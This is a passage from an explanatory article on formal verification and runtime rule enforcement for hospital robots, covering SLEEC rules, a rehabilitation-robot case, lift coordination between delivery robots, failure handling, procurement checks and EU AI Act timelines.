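4. The robot's control software carries out these tasks ahead of anything else it had planned, once it reaches a point where it can safely change course.

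This design mostly reacts to conditions by sending the robot new tasks. At a lift, an enforcer would also have to check each entry before it happens, because telling a robot to turn back does little good once two robots are stuck in the doorway.

### A rehabilitation robot with nine rules

The researchers' example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. It helps patients with diabetes follow an exercise programme and a strict diet. A smartwatch sends the robot each patient's heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Nine SLEEC rules cover training, meals and requests for data.

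Four experts reviewed the rules in separate interviews and generally found them correct. One pointed out that no rule covered a patient who complains of being tired during an exercise. The researchers added a rule that the robot should encourage the patient, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence.

The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold data when a patient hasn't consented. Two thought doing so protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it was only a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the legal explanation. The robot does the same thing either way, but the explanation could matter if a hospital later ranked autonomy above other principles.

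This review is weaker than a clinical approval. All four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, and the researchers revised the rules between interviews. The last expert asked for only minor changes, but the researchers had already fixed many of the problems after the earlier interviews.

The researchers then tested the software in 750 simulated situations with randomly chosen conditions, and it selected the expected action every time. The enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi to a small wheeled robot. Instructions reached the robot an average of 76 milliseconds after a condition changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Processing the rules accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the average delay.

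That part grows roughly with the square of the number of rules and exceptions, but a model about the size of a published set of 39 rules took only about 15 milliseconds. So speed is unlikely to be a problem for delivery robots, at least while the network is working.

The researchers also tried the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the correct actions. This prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it couldn't enforce either deadline in the lift case.

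### A nurse alert that depends on dreaming

The paper has a problem with exceptions that the perfect test score does not show. In the paper's explanation, the last exception whose condition is true takes priority. But its formula and code reach an exception only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions are also true.

The difference matters for the mealtime rule. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds them. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, and it alerts a nurse if this doesn't work within 5 minutes. If the patient is in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. As a last exception, the robot alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

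| Patient at risk of hypoglycaemia | Last true exception has priority | Formula and code |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Alert a nurse | Remind the patient to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Alert a nurse | Wake the patient gently |
| In REM sleep | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |

Under the formula, the robot alerts a nurse about the risk straight away only if the patient is in REM sleep. The tests were unlikely to reveal this, because their expected answers came from the same reading of the rules. The tests show that the software follows the formula, but a clinician would probably reject what the formula requires here.

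The exercise rule has the same structure. The robot would show the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition and then reports pain. To avoid unnecessary interruptions, the researchers placed the check for physical problems after the encouragement. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming, which a hospital would also have to check.

### Two enforcers at one lift

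SLEEC@run.time controls one robot. If two delivery robots each had their own enforcer with the rule "enter the lift only if it is free", both enforcers could detect a free lift at the same time and allow their robots to enter. The robots would then block each other at the door, although neither enforcer had made a mistake.

A shared record of who has the lift could prevent this, provided that a robot checks for "free" and writes "taken" in a single step. If these are separate steps, both robots can read "free" before either writes "taken".

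The record alone would give the lift to whichever robot claimed it first. A program has to compare the two requests if the blood is to go first. An arbiter can do this, or the robots can add their deadlines to the shared record and apply the same priority rule. The second option doesn't rely on a central program, but it fails if one robot decides before the other's request appears.

### When the arbiter stops responding

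A robot that gets no reply can't tell whether the arbiter has crashed, the network is slow or its own radio has failed, so it must never treat silence as permission. It also needs a plan for each place where it might lose contact. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar plan for a mine-inspection drone, which retraces its path and lands safely after a failure such as a lost signal.

| Where the robot is | What it should do |
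|---|---|
| Waiting without permission | Stay out, keep the doorway clear and alert staff after 15 seconds |
| Outside the lift with permission | Enter only if the permission is still valid and the lift is empty |
| In the lift | Finish the trip, leave the lift and save a record for the arbiter |

A permission should expire after, say, 30 seconds, so that a robot that breaks down on its way doesn't keep the lift reserved.

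These rules prevent a collision but could delay both patients. If staff took 6.3 minutes to reach the robots, the average in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, the blood would enter the lift at about minute 6.5 and arrive more than 4 minutes late.

The hospital could add a fallback for blood deliveries. If robot B has received no message from the arbiter by minute 1, it requests the lift directly from the lift's controller, and the blood arrives at minute 7. Robot A waits for the arbiter or for staff.

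The fallback is dangerous if the arbiter is still working but never received B's request, because it could send A just as B decides to go. The lift controller should therefore admit one robot at a time, whatever the arbiter or the robots have decided. The pain relief might still go first, but the robots would not collide. If the controller also fails, both robots should stay out of the lift.

An engineer can model these failures by letting the arbiter stop at any moment and any message get lost. The model checker should then still confirm that two robots are never in the lift together, even though it can no longer guarantee that the blood arrives on time.

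### Changing the rules without losing the guarantees

A new patient or hospital may need different rules. With SLEEC@run.time, staff can upload a new set while the robot is working, without changing the enforcement software. Calinescu and colleagues also keep the rules separate from the robot's main program, so a change in emergency procedures doesn't require retraining the whole robot.

When the rules change, the evidence that the software applies its rules correctly may still hold, but evidence about the old rules doesn't apply to the new ones. SLEEC@run.time checks a rule set by simulating random situations and looking for forbidden combinations, such as orders to open and close the same door. It also searches for rules that can never fire. Random simulation can miss a rare conflict, so a hospital should also run a conflict checker on every new version.

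Engineers can avoid some of this work by verifying a range of settings in advance, as with the ranking of deliveries. For example, if a person falls and refuses help, a ban on calls that lasts less than 2 minutes still leaves time to answer a later smoke alarm. A resident could therefore choose any ban under 2 minutes without a new check, provided that the robot answers earlier alarms at once. A request for a 3-minute ban would have to go back to the people who approve the rules.

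This works only for preferences the designers anticipated. If a patient asks for something that no setting covers, the team has to write a new rule and check it against the others. Calinescu and colleagues point to early work on robots that adapt to norms during operation, but keeping the guarantees is still an open problem.

The timing of a rule update also matters. Suppose a new rule set arrives at minute 3, while robot B is in the lift. If the new version starts with no record of B's trip, it could give robot A permission to enter. The arbiter should either load new rules only when the lift is empty and no permission is outstanding, or carry over its record of the lift's occupancy and outstanding permissions.

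### What to ask for before use

A hospital should ask for seven things before the robots start work. The middle column fills in the list for the lift case.

| What to ask for | Lift case | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, and who approved them | Blood within 8 minutes and pain relief within 10. If a delivery is late, alert a nurse and still deliver it. No clinician has approved these rules yet | Staff can't tell a fault from intended behaviour |
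| Allocation rule | Blood first, but the arbiter may pass over a request only once | The order may depend on which message arrives first |
| Model's assumptions | One robot per lift, trips of 6 minutes, correct labels and a working arbiter | Staff can't tell when a proof has stopped applying |
| Properties checked, with results and counterexamples | Five properties, listed below | "Verified" has no definite meaning |
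| Tests on real equipment | None yet | The evidence covers only the model |
| Logs | Times of each request, permission, entry, exit and delivery, with the version of the rules | Investigators can't work out which assumption failed |
| Procedure for changes | Senior clinicians approve new rules, engineers repeat the checks, and staff can restore the old version | The evidence may describe software that is no longer in use |

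The allocation rule should also cover ties. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a program that compares two actions by counting the norms each would break at each priority level, starting with the highest. If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports that the rules don't determine the choice, and a person can decide. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. If nobody at the lift answers in time and the arbiter uses its default, the log should record this.

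Their program also lists the norms that its chosen action breaks, and the arbiter's log should do the same. Entries such as "blood sent first, pain relief 2 minutes late" are more useful than "rule followed" because they show how often a rule leaves patients worse off even when it works as intended.

For the lift case, the list of properties would look like this:

| Property | Result | Counterexample |
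|---|---|---|
| Two robots are never in the lift together | Holds | – |
| If both deliveries are ready at minute 0, both are on time | Fails | The blood goes first, and the pain relief arrives at minute 12 |
| If both deliveries are ready at minute 0 and the lift is free, the blood is on time | Holds | – |
| The pain relief arrives within 18 minutes, however much blood follows | Holds | – |
| Blood goes first whenever both robots are waiting | Fails | More blood is waiting at minute 6, but it is the pain relief's turn |

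The first failure comes from having one lift, and the second from the limit that stops pain relief from being delayed forever, so neither is a programming error. A supplier that listed only the three successes would be hiding the results that clinicians most need to consider.

Tests on real equipment should start by checking the assumptions. If staff timed 300 lift trips and none took longer than 6 minutes, up to about 1.2 per cent of trips could still take longer, by the Clopper–Pearson method. The sample also has to include visiting hours, since 300 trips at night would be weak evidence of how long trips take in the afternoon.

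The hospital should then cause some failures on purpose. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on grasping space debris in which researchers introduced faults and confirmed that runtime monitors could detect them. At the lift, testers could switch off the arbiter, hold the door open and put the wrong label on a cabinet. The last test would probably show that the robots need a way to scan a cabinet's contents.

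The lift case isn't ready for a ward because it has had no clinical approval or physical tests. Once clinicians have approved the rules and the robots have passed tests away from patients, a trial with a staff member at the lift would be a reasonable next step.

### Laws and standards in December 2026

Neither the EU AI Act nor the EU's medical device rules require formal verification. The AI Act will demand a good deal of other evidence for high-risk systems, but those requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates:

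- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

In July, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these later dates, partly because technical standards were not ready. If a system meets a harmonised EU standard, the Act presumes that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a web page that has since been updated, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October.

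The Act may not cover every part of the lift system. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, so it could exclude a simple arbiter but would cover a robot's trained vision system. For AI in products, the Act's requirements then depend largely on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

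The July regulation excludes AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, but includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. A failure in dispatch software could delay blood for a bleeding patient, even though the supplier might call the software an efficiency tool. The hospital should ask the supplier for a written classification with reasons.

Delivery robots probably count as machinery. The July regulation exempts AI in machinery from most of the Act and instead requires the Commission to add equivalent protections to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

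Whether medical device rules apply to a robot depends on its manufacturer's intended purpose. A robot that only carries medicine is probably not a medical device, but one that monitors glucose to guide treatment may be. The rules require manufacturers to verify and validate their software but do not require a mathematical proof. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so a buyer should check which version is in force.

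A hospital that buys a high-risk robot now may never receive the technical documentation that the Act will require for newer models. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

The main ethical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none makes a formal proof a general condition of use. BS 8611:2023 is British guidance on the ethical design and use of robots. IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001-2021 defines levels of transparency for groups such as users and accident investigators. Calinescu and colleagues cite the first two among the sources for rule writers, but warn that high-level principles give little guidance on what a particular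 machine should do. A hospital that wants a proof about its arbiter should require it in the purchase contract and list the properties to prove.
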